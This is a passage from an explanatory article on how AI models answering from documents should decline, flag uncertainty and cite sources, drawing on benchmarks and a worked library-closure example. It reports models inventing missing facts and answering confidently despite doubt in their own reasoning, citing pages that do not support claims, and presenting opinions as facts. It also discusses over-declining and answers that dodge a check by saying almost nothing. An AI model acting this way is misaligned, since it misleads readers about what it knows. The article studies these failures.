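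Besides missing documents, AbstentionBench's 20 datasets cover questions with false premises, questions that nobody can answer, and questions that leave out something essential. In one example, a dog's owner asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that size made almost no difference to how well they declined, with Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters doing about equally well on average.

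Training models to reason made them worse at declining to answer. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models from which developers had built them. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the focus of the reasoning training. The reasoning models often made up the missing information and gave a definite answer. Their written reasoning often expressed doubt that the final answer left out. A detailed instruction about when to abstain helped without causing many unnecessary abstentions, which suggests that part of the problem is a default that developers can change.

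*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with people on questions that sometimes lacked necessary information. Every model was worse than the people at recognizing when to abstain. When a model's reasoning did identify the missing information, it usually did so within about the first quarter of the text, and the model then kept going. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not.

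The comparison slightly favors people, who saw examples of both kinds of question first and then chose between two buttons, while the models had to write an answer. The finding about the first quarter doesn't depend on that comparison. It suggests that many failures to decline happen after the model has already identified the problem, as one would expect if training had rewarded it for always producing an answer. Developers may therefore gain more from separately checking whether the documents are sufficient than from asking the model to think for longer.

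### What declining too often costs

The simplest safeguard is to decline whenever the documents are insufficient. In Joren and colleagues' tests, models correctly answered between 35% and 62% of the questions with insufficient documents, and this rule would have lost all of those answers. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Suppose a model would answer 60 of 100 such questions correctly and 40 wrongly, and that a right answer scores 1 point and declining scores 0. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, answering them all scores 60 − 120 = −60, so declining is better. If a wrong answer loses 0.5 points, answering them all scores 60 − 20 = 40, so answering is better.

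Caution can also reduce the number of correct answers when the documents are sufficient. On PFaithBench, Olmo-3-7B answered only 37.9% of those questions correctly, while the larger Olmo-3.1-32B answered 67.5% correctly with an over-answering rate less than five percentage points higher. Part of that difference comes from the larger model's greater ability, but it shows that a model can keep over-answering low without declining half of the answerable questions. Similarly, when Joren and colleagues trained a Mistral model on examples of "I don't know", it declined more often and gave fewer correct answers.

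Models also decline to answer more often when the documents contradict what they learned in training. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B declined 13.9% of the questions in one part of PFaithBench when the documents agreed with the real world, and 45.8% of the same questions when the documents gave counterfactual answers. Declining is sometimes sensible, because the document may be wrong, but when the model's knowledge is out of date, it withholds a correct answer that the document supplies.

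A model that declines to answer may also withhold a useful partial answer. Neither benchmark can measure this loss, because AbstentionBench counts partial answers as abstentions and PFaithBench has no category for them. If a model asked when the library will reopen writes only "I don't know", it leaves out the expected end date of the repairs, which the reader could have used to decide when to call.

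A reader who gets no answer may also look for one elsewhere. None of these studies followed users to see how often this happens or what they found, but the rule can take it into account. Suppose the reader will turn to another source, which has a probability q of being right. Declining is then worth what that source is worth:

a = qb − (1 − q)c

Substituting this into the threshold formula gives (a + c)/(b + c) = q, so the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than the source the reader will use next. If the reader will phone the library, whose staff are right 98% of the time, the model should usually leave the question to them. If the reader will just guess, an uncertain answer from the model may be better. The time and effort of calling the library lower the threshold. With b = 1 and c = 3, counting them as a loss of 0.4 lowers it from 0.98 to 0.88.

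This is also why declining is more useful when it directs the reader to a better source. After a bare "I don't know", the reader has to choose the next source and may choose badly. A reply such as "The notice doesn't say, but the library's staff should know" helps them choose well.

### A partial answer to the library question

The rule works best when the model applies it to each claim separately. Suppose an answer contains five independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being right. The chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the threshold is 75%, a model that judged the answer as a whole would withhold all of it, even though each claim would pass on its own.

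The reader of the library's notice asked what to do with a book due on 16 March and when the library reopens. The table applies the values from the start of this section to five claims. The chances are illustrative, because the notice gives no basis for exact ones.

| Claim | Chance of being right | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The library charges no fines during the closure. | 0.99 | State plainly |
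| Mill Street will take the book up to Saturday 14 March or from Tuesday 17 March. | 0.97 | State plainly |
| According to the notice, the repairs should end about Friday 20 March. | 0.95 | State plainly |
| The library will be open again by the end of March. | 0.80 | Flag |
| The library will reopen on its first opening day after 20 March. | 0.49 | Decline |

The last two claims are both about when the library reopens, and the vaguer one is more likely to be right. A model can often make an uncertain claim safe to give by making it less specific. But vagueness reduces b, the value of a right answer. "The library will reopen this year" is almost certainly true, but it is too vague to help someone with an overdue book.

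What the reader has allowed still limits which claims the model may use. The estimate for the end of March relies on general knowledge about how far building work overruns, so a model told to use only the notice should leave it out. For a reader who has set no such restriction, the model could write:

"You can return the book to Mill Street up to Saturday 14 March or from Tuesday 17 March. The branch is shut on the 16th, but the library charges no fines while it is closed. The notice doesn't give a reopening date, but it says the repairs should take ten working days, which would end about 20 March. Building work often overruns, but the library will probably be open again by the end of the month. I suggest checking with the staff before you go."

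The sentence about the missing date is essential, because without it the reader could easily assume that the library reopens on 20 March.

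## Flagging what was added and how sure it is

When a model makes a claim that goes beyond the documents, the reader needs to know where the claim comes from, so they can check it, and how likely it is to be true, so they can decide how far to rely on it. Knowing the source isn't enough to judge whether a claim is true. The Eiffel Tower is in Paris even if the supplied passage leaves that out, and a misprinted dose is wrong even though it comes straight from the help page.

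A single hedge word often fails to separate where a claim came from and how sure it is. In "The library apparently reopens on 20 March", the word "apparently" could mean that the notice gives the date, that the model inferred it, or that the model imperfectly recalled something similar. A longer sentence avoids this: "The notice allows ten working days for the repairs, so they should end about 20 March, but it gives no reopening date."

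A model can also identify a source correctly without taking its reliability into account. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources, along with each source's record of past accuracy. The researchers asked which source had the better record and, separately, which report the model favored, then swapped the records. Qwen3.8-27B named the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, but the swap had no net effect on its choices, while GPT-6 Sol changed its choice every time. A model may therefore state its source accurately but give a likelihood that doesn't reflect how reliable that source is.

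### Forms a flag can take

| Form | Example | What the reader learns | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution in the sentence | "The notice says the work should take ten working days." | The source | The source may be wrong. |
| Stated premise | "If the work finishes on time, the library could reopen on 21 March." | What the claim depends on | The reader may not know how likely the premise is. |
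| Likelihood in words | "The library will probably be open by the end of March." | Roughly how likely the claim is | Readers interpret "probably" differently. |
| Likelihood as a number | "There is an 80% chance that it will be open by then." | The same, more exactly | The number may have no basis. |
| Separate passage | "Not from the notice: building work often overruns." | The source of everything in the passage | Readers may skip it or copy the answer without it. |
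| Citation to an exact passage | A link to the notice's second sentence | Where to check | The passage may not support the claim. |

Attribution takes only a few words and is the most useful form for anyone who will quote the answer. A stated premise works best when the reader can check it more easily than the model can. For example, someone who uses the library every week knows whether it opens on Saturdays. But a premise can also hide the doubtful part of a claim. "If the library waives the fine, you will owe nothing" is true, but it doesn't help the reader judge whether the library will waive the fine.

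A separate passage works well for software that has a comments field, or for a reader who wants the document's contents kept apart from outside information. It works less well when an outside fact changes the meaning of a particular sentence. For example, a remark about delays should appear beside the date it affects.

Flags can also show why the model is unsure. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, point out that a model may be unsure because the question is ambiguous or because it lacks a fact, and that the two cases need different wording. A reader told "It depends which branch you mean" can clarify the question, while one told "The notice gives no date" can check with the library.

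### What three newsroom tools left unflagged

An answer that drops an attribution can turn an accurate report of someone's opinion into an unsupported statement of fact. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, found this when they tested three tools that journalists can use to question documents. They collected 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers about efforts to ban TikTok in the US. They wrote five queries, ranging from a broad request for the main arguments for a ban to a request for specific testimony with page numbers, and ran each one with 10, 100 and all 300 documents. ChatGPT accepted at most 100 documents, so it produced only 10 answers. One of the researchers then checked every answer sentence by sentence.

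| Tool | Answers | Answers with a hallucination | Average number of hallucinations in those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 10 | 4 (40%) | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 6 (40%) | 4 |
| NotebookLM | 15 | 2 (13%) | 3 |

The paper's results section swaps the counts for ChatGPT and Gemini, but its methods section and its other figures fit the table. The averages imply 36 hallucinations, two thirds of them from Gemini. Hagar and colleagues rated half of all the hallucinations as moderate and five as alarming.

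Most of the errors were overconfident interpretation. The tools described documents in ways the text did not support, such as by claiming that an article was "written for a general audience". They also presented opinions as facts, which Hagar and colleagues call *attribution drift*. For example, a senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement about TikTok's dangers. The tools sometimes hedged with phrases such as "is seen as", but without identifying who held the view.

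The paper concludes that models "don't invent facts", which goes too far. Several of the errors contained made-up quotations, and ChatGPT described a possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea that wasn't in the document it cited. The paper also doesn't count interpretive errors separately, so it is unclear how large a majority they were.

The error rates are rough, because one more bad answer would have raised NotebookLM's rate from 13% to 20%. Hagar and colleagues suggest that NotebookLM did better because it cites passages for its answers. That is plausible, but the tools also used different models and search methods, and the study could not separate these causes. All three tools have changed since the tests in July and August 2025.

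### Whether the wording matches the model's confidence

Yona and colleagues want a model's wording to match its internal confidence, which they define by how likely it is to give the same answer if asked again. They call this "faithful uncertainty", where "faithful" refers to the model's own state rather than to a document. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a score for this match. A model scores 1 if its wording always fits its confidence, 0.5 if the two are unrelated, and 0 if it sounds surest when its confidence is lowest. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5. Yona and colleagues report that leading models in 2024 matched the two poorly and usually sounded sure even when they were likely to contradict themselves.

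A model with a perfect score can still be wrong, because if it gives the same wrong answer every time, it will sound confident and its wording will match its confidence. It may also plainly state a fact it is sure of from memory without telling the reader that the fact isn't in the document.

Another way to judge wording is to compare it with how often the model is right. The usual measure, *expected calibration error*, sorts N answers into bands according to how confident the model was:

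ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b. If a model is about 80% confident in one band of answers but gets only 60% of them right, that band has a gap of 0.2. The formula averages these gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, used this measure to compare four signs of confidence in 23 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The probability a model assigned to its chosen option was the best guide to whether it was right, followed by how often it gave the same answer in ten attempts. Hedged wording came third, and stated percentages came last. Models tended to state multiples of five, and sometimes stated confidence below 25% on questions with four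 options, where a random guess has a 25% chance of being right.

When some of the models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list, hedges (error 0.49) did slightly better than internal probabilities (0.54), but both were poor. The questions came without documents. Calibration improved with model size, so leading models may do better.

The researchers also asked up to ten people per language to mark the lowest and highest confidence that each of 80 hedged answers suggested. The average range was 23 percentage points wide in English and 29 in Hindi. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest hedges than speakers of the other languages did. A translated answer may therefore sound more or less certain than the original.

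In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells models to express uncertainty in ordinary language and avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. The results for stated percentages support that default. A percentage is easier to justify when it comes from the document, as in "The forecast gives a 70% chance of rain", because the reader can check it.

### How readers respond

Even a well-chosen flag helps only if readers respond to it sensibly. Kim, Liao and colleagues tested this in a 2024 experiment with 404 people, which *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) summarizes. When answers began with wording such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with the system less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This may be because "I'm not sure" clearly refers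 to the system's own knowledge, while "It's not clear" could refer to the evidence, the question or the system. That explanation is tentative because the summary gives no direct test of the difference between the two phrases.

A study that compared more designs had less encouraging results. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), Villavicencio, Pan and Wang asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions and showed them an AI answer to each. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw either a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step in a diagram of the reasoning, or red shading on words the model had generated with less confidence. Everyone could open links or search the web before deciding.

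None of the three designs made people more accurate. They answered 62% to 65% of the questions correctly, compared with 66% for the group that saw no uncertainty. Shading words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and agreement rose for both right and wrong answers. With the diagram, people clicked a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere, but these people were no more accurate than the group that saw no uncertainty, and they were less confident in their answers.

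The study used an old model, GPT-4o-mini, and each design calculated uncertainty differently, so the results may not depend only on how detailed the flags were. Shading is also a poor substitute for a written flag. A model can be uncertain about a word because several synonyms would fit, and readers can't tell from red shading whether the fact, its source or just the phrasing is in doubt.

### Citations that do not support their sentence

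A citation lets the reader check the source, but the citation itself can be wrong. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes citations to sources that don't exist from citations to real sources that don't support the claim. The second kind is harder to notice, since the link works and the page looks relevant.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with citations. They checked whether each link worked, then used a judge model to decide whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. Nearly all the leading models' links worked, and more than 80% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159 checks, and 94% of its citations were on topic, but the cited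 pages supported only 48% of its cited claims.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources.

Their method may exaggerate the problem. If a passage ended with one citation, they applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any the model had added as its own commentary. But a reader could easily make the same assumption, so those sentences may still mislead.

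An earlier evaluation cited in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* found citation accuracy ranging from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI search and research tools, found 40% to 80%. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that only 30% to 46% of all claims were supported by the citation attached to them, though some of the rest had support from another cited page or from a search result the model hadn't cited. These tests count different things, so they don't establish a single error rate. They also used web pages, and a model citing one short notice should do better.

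A true claim can have a bad citation. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes how ChemCrow, an AI system for chemistry, planned correct syntheses but credited the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials. A chemist who trusted the plan would get the right product but cite the wrong paper for the method.

Bad citations are especially harmful because readers tend to treat a citation as a sign of quality. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that users tend to trust answers with references even if the references are irrelevant or invented. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviewed earlier experiments and found that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust when they only weakly support the answer. A model can save the reader from opening the source by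 quoting the relevant words beside the claim, but the reader still has to compare the two because even an exact quotation may not support the claim.

### When a flag is worth including

One objection to flags is that they excuse guessing. Yona and colleagues define a hallucination as a confident error, so a mistake with a suitable hedge becomes "a hypothesis offered for consideration". By that definition, "Mill Street may have a 24-hour book drop" might not be a hallucination. But adding "may" only turns a fabrication into speculation, and someone could still make a late-night trip because of it.

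Yona and colleagues reply that hedging saves much useful information. They simulated a model that was wrong 25% of the time and had a typical ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. To cut its errors to 5% by declining to answer, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. That is a good reason to allow uncertain answers, but not baseless ones. A model working from documents should therefore include a flagged claim only if it can give a reason for the claim and the claim is likely enough to be worth the risk. It can give a reason for expecting delays, because building work often overruns, but it has none for the book drop and should leave that out.

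The opposite worry is that a model flags everything and readers stop paying attention. AI products already carry general warnings that they can make mistakes, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that users often accept wrong answers anyway. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but readers can't tell which answers to doubt.

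A sensible rule is to flag only what would change the reader's decision. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI similarly advises models to express uncertainty when doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". The words "or should" cover a reader who would ignore a serious warning. OpenAI also ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right answer, so an unnecessary hedge makes a good answer worse. OpenAI has since revised the Spec, but Mowshowitz considers the new version similar in philosophy and practice.

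Suppose a wasted trip to the library costs the reader 3 and a phone call costs 0.4. If (1 − p) is the chance that a claim is wrong, relying on it without calling costs 3(1 − p) on average. The reader should call if:

3(1 − p) > 0.4

That is true when p is below about 0.87. With an illustrative 49% chance that the library reopens on its first opening day after 20 March, relying on that date has an expected cost of about 1.5, so a flag that prompts a call is worth including. If a claim has a 99% chance of being right, the expected cost is only 0.03, and the reader can safely rely on the claim without a flag.

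The rule is harder to apply when the model doesn't know what the reader will do with the answer. A journalist may need the source of every claim, because a senator's opinion and a court's finding support different stories. Someone returning a book rarely needs that much detail. If the purpose is unclear, the model should at least flag doubtful claims that could lead to a serious or irreversible mistake.

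Some people also find hedged answers irritating and prefer a confident tone. Yona and colleagues respond that a model can flag a single date or line of code and leave the rest unmarked. But Villavicencio and colleagues' study, which used shaded words, shows that marking a small part of the text isn't enough to make readers careful. A short written reason beside the doubtful claim may work better, but these studies did not test that on questions that documents only partly answer.

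### Three answers to the library question

An unflagged answer about the book due on Monday 16 March and the reopening date might be:

> You can take the book to the Mill Street branch by Saturday 14 March or from Tuesday 17 March. There are no fines during the closure. The library reopens on Saturday 21 March, and you won't owe anything if you bring the book back then.

The first two sentences are well supported. The last one states a guess about the date as fact and adds a promise that isn't in the notice. Because all three sound equally confident, the reader could keep the book, find the library still closed on the 21st, and later pay a fine.

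An over-flagged answer avoids those mistakes but is hard to use:

> According to the notice, which may be out of date, you can apparently return the book to Mill Street. The branch is probably shut on Monday 16 March, although I can't be certain. Fines seem to be suspended during the closure. If "working days" means Monday to Friday, and if there are no public holidays, the repairs might end around 20 March, but this is only an estimate. The library could possibly reopen after that. I may have made mistakes, so please check everything with the library.

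None of this is false, but the answer is worded as doubtfully about the fines, which the notice covers explicitly, as about the reopening date, which the notice doesn't give. Readers who take the warnings seriously will call about everything, while those who have learned to skip them will miss the one about the reopening date.

A well-flagged answer saves its warnings for the points that could change the reader's plans:

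> You can return the book to the Mill Street branch by Saturday 14 March or from Tuesday 17 March, since it is closed on the due date. There are no fines while the library is closed. The notice gives no reopening date, but it allows ten working days for the repairs, which would end about Friday 20 March. There is nothing in the notice about delays, but building work often overruns, so it's worth calling before you go. If you want to keep the book until the library reopens, you may want to ask when fines start again, because the notice suspends them only during the closure.

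The model didn't need to add that the notice never explicitly rules out Monday opening at Mill Street, because a reader who goes on one of the listed days loses nothing if the branch is also open on Mondays. The remark about delays is marked as coming from outside the notice, and it gives the reader a reason to call. If the reader had asked for an answer based only on the notice, the model should have left out that remark but kept the advice to call, because the missing date is reason enough.

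## Checking an answer on more than two levels

The well-flagged answer about the library book restates parts of the notice, works out a date from it, and adds a remark about building delays that comes from outside the notice. A checker with only two verdicts, supported and unsupported, would have to fail that remark, even though it is useful and openly marked as outside information. A looser standard that passed the remark might also pass invented details such as the book drop. A checker with more levels can separate these cases, but in tests so far models have often confused the middle levels.

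### From answer to verdict

A person or a judge model can check an answer in five steps:

1. *Split the answer into claims*, keeping each conclusion together with the reasons given for it.
2. *Find the evidence for each claim* in the documents, including any passage that counts against it.
3. *Assign a level of support.*
4. *Compare the wording with the level*, to see whether the answer flags what it added.
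5. *Check separately that the answer meets the request.*

Ispas, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, automate a two-level version of the first three steps. A language model breaks the answer into short statements and marks each one as passed or failed against the supplied passage. The score is the share that passed:

faithfulness = passed / (passed + failed)

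One of their examples is "Albert Einstein was born in Barcelona Spain, 1879", which splits into statements about the country, the city and the year. If a checker compares these with a passage about Einstein's childhood in Germany, the country and the city both fail. If the passage confirms the year, the answer scores 1/3, although most readers would say it contains one mistake. The score therefore depends on how finely the checker splits the answer. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which one method found an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another found 32.9, so percentages from different methods are not comparable.

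For people, the second step can be the slowest. The annotators for *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* spent most of their time looking for the relevant passage, and used a tool that highlighted likely ones. A judge model should copy out the passage it relies on so a person can quickly check its verdict.

The fourth step needs its own rule, because a claim can have good support and still mislead if the answer words it too strongly.

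| Level of support | What the wording should do |
|---|---|
| The documents state or entail the claim. | State it plainly. |
| The claim also needs an outside fact. | Give the outside fact, unless the intended reader already knows it. |
| The documents make the claim likely. | Say that it is likely, and why. |
| The claim is speculation or fabrication. | No wording is enough, so the claim should go. |
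| The documents contradict the claim. | Remove it, unless the answer is openly correcting an error in the documents. |

The unflagged answer about the library book said that the library reopens on Saturday 21 March and that the reader won't owe anything if they return the book then. The first claim is worded too strongly, since the notice gives that date as possible but not certain. The second lacks support. A two-level checker would reject both without showing that the first only needs rewording. None of the benchmarks below scores wording separately, so the evidence on how well checkers work is mostly about the third step.

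### How splitting can destroy an inference

Many checkers split an answer into the smallest claims they can. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) requires that a checker be able to judge each claim without the surrounding text. An inference often fails this requirement because its premises are in that text.

Suppose an answer says, "Nicklaus won six green jackets, which go to the winner of the Masters, so he won the Masters six times." Splitting it gives three claims. The article supports the six jackets but doesn't mention what the jacket is for or that he won the Masters six times, so the sentence scores 1/3, the same as the false sentence about Einstein. A checker that kept the sentence whole could verify that the conclusion follows from the article and one well-known fact.

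Splitting a sentence can also hide a bad inference. "The company dropped the supplier because it raised its prices" becomes "The company dropped the supplier" and "The supplier raised its prices". The emails support both claims, so the sentence gets a perfect score, even though the emails never give the reason for the decision. The split removed "because", which was the only doubtful part. An attribution such as "the senator said" or a condition such as "if the work finishes on time" can disappear in the same way.

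Newer splitters are designed to prevent this. The method in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reads the two sentences before and after each sentence, and preserves the relationships between claims. *TriQua* (2026) uses a fuller format for claims that need details such as a cause, a sequence or a source. These changes should keep the word "because", but the detail about the green jacket may still be lost. Rewriting "he won it six times" as "Jack Nicklaus won the Masters six times" makes the claim clear on its own, but doesn't supply the fact that supports it.

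It is also uncertain whether splitting makes checkers more accurate overall. *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for specialized checkers, at two to four times the cost, and advised against splitting until it brings a clear benefit. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested seven specialized detectors on four datasets, using both whole summaries and separate claims. On average, four detectors did better with separate claims and three with whole summaries. These averages mix restatements with inferences, so they may hide a larger effect on inferences.

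A reasonable compromise is to split restatements and keep inferences whole. For an inference, the checker first looks for support for each premise, then determines whether the conclusion follows from the premises. An outside premise affects the level of the conclusion but doesn't count as a separate failure.

### How well models recognize the levels

Ding and colleagues asked five general-purpose models to label VeriGray's sentences, using the dataset's own label definitions. They measured *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of faithful sentences that a checker passes and the share of unfaithful ones that it catches. A checker that passes everything scores 50%. DeepSeek-R1 did best, scoring 78.6% and catching 64% of the unfaithful sentences. GPT-5 came second, scoring 75.4% and catching 58%. DeepSeek-V3 raised few false alarms but caught only 19% of the unfaithful sentences.

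These figures leave out the gray area that VeriGray was built to study, because Ding and colleagues first removed the sentences labeled Out-Dependent (which need outside knowledge), Ambiguous or No-Fact. When they scored each label separately, all five models did poorly on Out-Dependent and Ambiguous sentences. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models lacked the necessary outside knowledge, since the annotators could search the web and the models could not. The opposite problem is also possible, where a model that knows who wears the green jacket treats the article as if it had explained this.

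GPT-5 may also have had a small advantage because it was one of the five models whose disagreements with the annotators led to a review of the labels. That review could have moved some labels toward GPT-5's verdicts.

To use every label, Ding and colleagues also calculate a *ranking loss*. They order the labels by faithfulness, from Contradicting at the bottom through Fabricated, Ambiguous, No-Fact, Out-Dependent and Implicitly-Supported to Explicitly-Supported at the top. They then take every pair of sentences with different labels and check whether the detector puts the two in the right order:

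L = (1 / |P|) · Σ ( 1[f(x) < f(x′)] + ½ · 1[f(x) = f(x′)] )

P is the set of pairs in which the annotators ranked x above x′, |P| is the number of such pairs, and f is the detector's verdict. Each 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A reversed pair counts as 1 and a tie counts as ½. A perfect order scores 0, and a detector that gives every sentence the same verdict scores 0.5.

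Three of the library sentences show why this suits graded labels. Sentence (a), about fines, is Explicitly-Supported; sentence (c), about the end of the work, is Out-Dependent; and sentence (f), about the book drop, is Fabricated.

| Two-way verdicts | Pairs in the right order | Ties | Reversed pairs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass (a), fail (c) and (f) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Pass (a) and (c), fail (f) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.17 |
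| Pass (a) and (f), fail (c) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The measure works with either policy on outside knowledge but penalizes a checker for rating an invention above a sound conclusion. A checker that separated all three sentences would score 0.

DeepSeek-R1 had a loss of 0.344 and GPT-5 had 0.357. These results are better than they look, because Ding and colleagues reduced every detector's verdicts to two groups before scoring, which makes many ties unavoidable. With VeriGray's mix of labels, even a flawless two-way detector would have a loss of about 0.17. The measure also penalizes all reversals equally, so rating a restatement below a sound inference adds as much to the loss as rating it below a contradiction, although the second mistake is much worse.

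### Checking inferences

Detectors that can find invented facts may still miss unsupported conclusions. Tang and colleagues tested a detector trained on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people had marked unsupported and contradictory content. Its F1 score was 45.3 on CogniBench's factual statements, but only 11.2 on its cognitive statements, which infer, explain, evaluate or predict. F1 combines precision P, the share of a detector's alarms that are right, with recall R, the share of errors that it catches:

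F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

CogniDet, which Tang and colleagues trained on their own automatically labeled conversations, scored 64.4 on factual statements and 73.8 on cognitive ones. The second score is weak evidence that it can tell sound inferences from unsupported ones, because CogniBench's annotators counted 64.8% of cognitive statements as hallucinations. A detector that flagged every cognitive statement would have a precision of 64.8%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 79. (The exact figure depends on sentence length, which the scoring takes into account.) On factual statements, flagging everything would score only about 24. The RAGTruth detector's drop is more informative, because a higher share of errors normally makes a high F1 easier to reach.

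Tang and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the training conversations. At first, it accepted true facts that were missing from the text and rejected conclusions that the human annotators considered sound, such as the one about the store's age policy. The team added examples of both mistakes to the instructions and took the majority label from five attempts, after which the labels scored 81.9 on cognitive statements.

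Examples help even more when they come from the same document. Tamber and colleagues built FaithJudge, which shows a judge model other summaries of an article, along with people's verdicts on them, before it judges a new one. With nine such summaries, OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on *FaithBench*, compared with 68.8% for the best method without such examples. But people must first label several summaries of every article, which is feasible for a leaderboard that reuses the same articles but not for a help page that receives new questions and documents every day.

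The 84.0% also excludes summaries that annotators labeled benign because world knowledge or logic supported the addition. When Tamber and colleagues asked for a three-way verdict, FaithJudge labeled only 10 of the 84 benign cases correctly and classified 51 as consistent and 23 as unwanted. Even with good examples, the judge could not reliably identify acceptable additions.

Some apparent mistakes by checkers are mistakes in the human labels. Seo and colleagues looked for wrong labels by comparing the labels in existing datasets with the verdicts of several judge models. This method cannot distinguish a wrong label from an ambiguous example, as Ding and colleagues point out, so a person still has to review each disagreement. It also misses any error that the judges share with the annotator. Since some examples are ambiguous, a perfect score on such datasets would partly reflect agreement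 with arbitrary labels.

A model can also reach a right answer through a bad inference. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) collected step-by-step reasoning from ten models answering questions from documents, and people labeled each step. They counted a step as faithful if the documents supported it directly or it followed logically from them. Of the reasoning chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer.

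Pham and colleagues then tested how well models could find the unfaithful steps and name the kind of error. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an F1 of 81.5 for finding them and 72.1 for naming the error. GPT-5.4 was nearly as good at finding them (78.5) but much worse at naming the error (58.4). Anyone fixing the answer needs to know the kind of error, because softer wording might repair an "overreaching claim", a conclusion stronger than its premises, while a fabricated premise has to be removed. The test deliberately uses cases on which three judge models had disagreed, so scores on ordinary reasoning are probably higher.

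The instructions made a large difference. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, scored 77.5 when given the whole chain and a list of error types, and 68.8 without the list. Judging one step at a time, with only the earlier steps in view, lowered its score to 67.3 but raised Qwen3.5-27B's from 74.6 to 75.6. Developers therefore have to test which arrangement suits their model.

*GRACE* identifies kinds of error, but it has no level for acceptable additions. It gives the same label to steps that bring in outside knowledge, invent evidence, or draw inferences that go beyond the evidence. That label covers 46.2% of errors in the half of the benchmark about using evidence. A model trained to avoid every step with that label would also learn to avoid acceptable additions, such as an explanation of the green jacket.

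### Preventing short, empty answers from winning

A test that only checks for unsupported claims favors answers that make few claims. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a system could avoid hallucinations by copying the article. It could also avoid them by writing almost nothing.

Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, tried to remove this incentive. Google's benchmark has 1,719 requests, each with a document and an instruction to answer only from it. Judge models disqualify any answer that doesn't properly address the request. For example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model replies that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The reply is faithful to the financial report, but it gives no reasons, so it scores nothing. Any remaining answer fails if it contains a single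 unsupported claim.

The filter was fairly weak. In the original version, an answer was disqualified only if all three judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) labeled it ineligible. Each judge was right 67% to 70% of the time on a test set of 450 labeled answers, where always giving the more common label would have been right 67% of the time. Disqualification lowered the models' scores by only 1% to 5%, but this moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. Requiring all three judges to agree protects good short answers, but it probably lets many vague ones through.

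The judges have since become better at catching unsupported claims. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and compared the old and new judges with human ratings of 320 answers. The published figures imply that the old judges caught between 15% and 29% of the answers with unsupported claims, while Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 49% and GPT-5 caught 68%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrongly rejected 17% of the fully supported answers, and GPT-5 wrongly rejected 27%.

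The table gives some of the scores from December 2025. The first column is for questions about documents, and the other three are for FACTS Multimodal, a companion test with questions about images.

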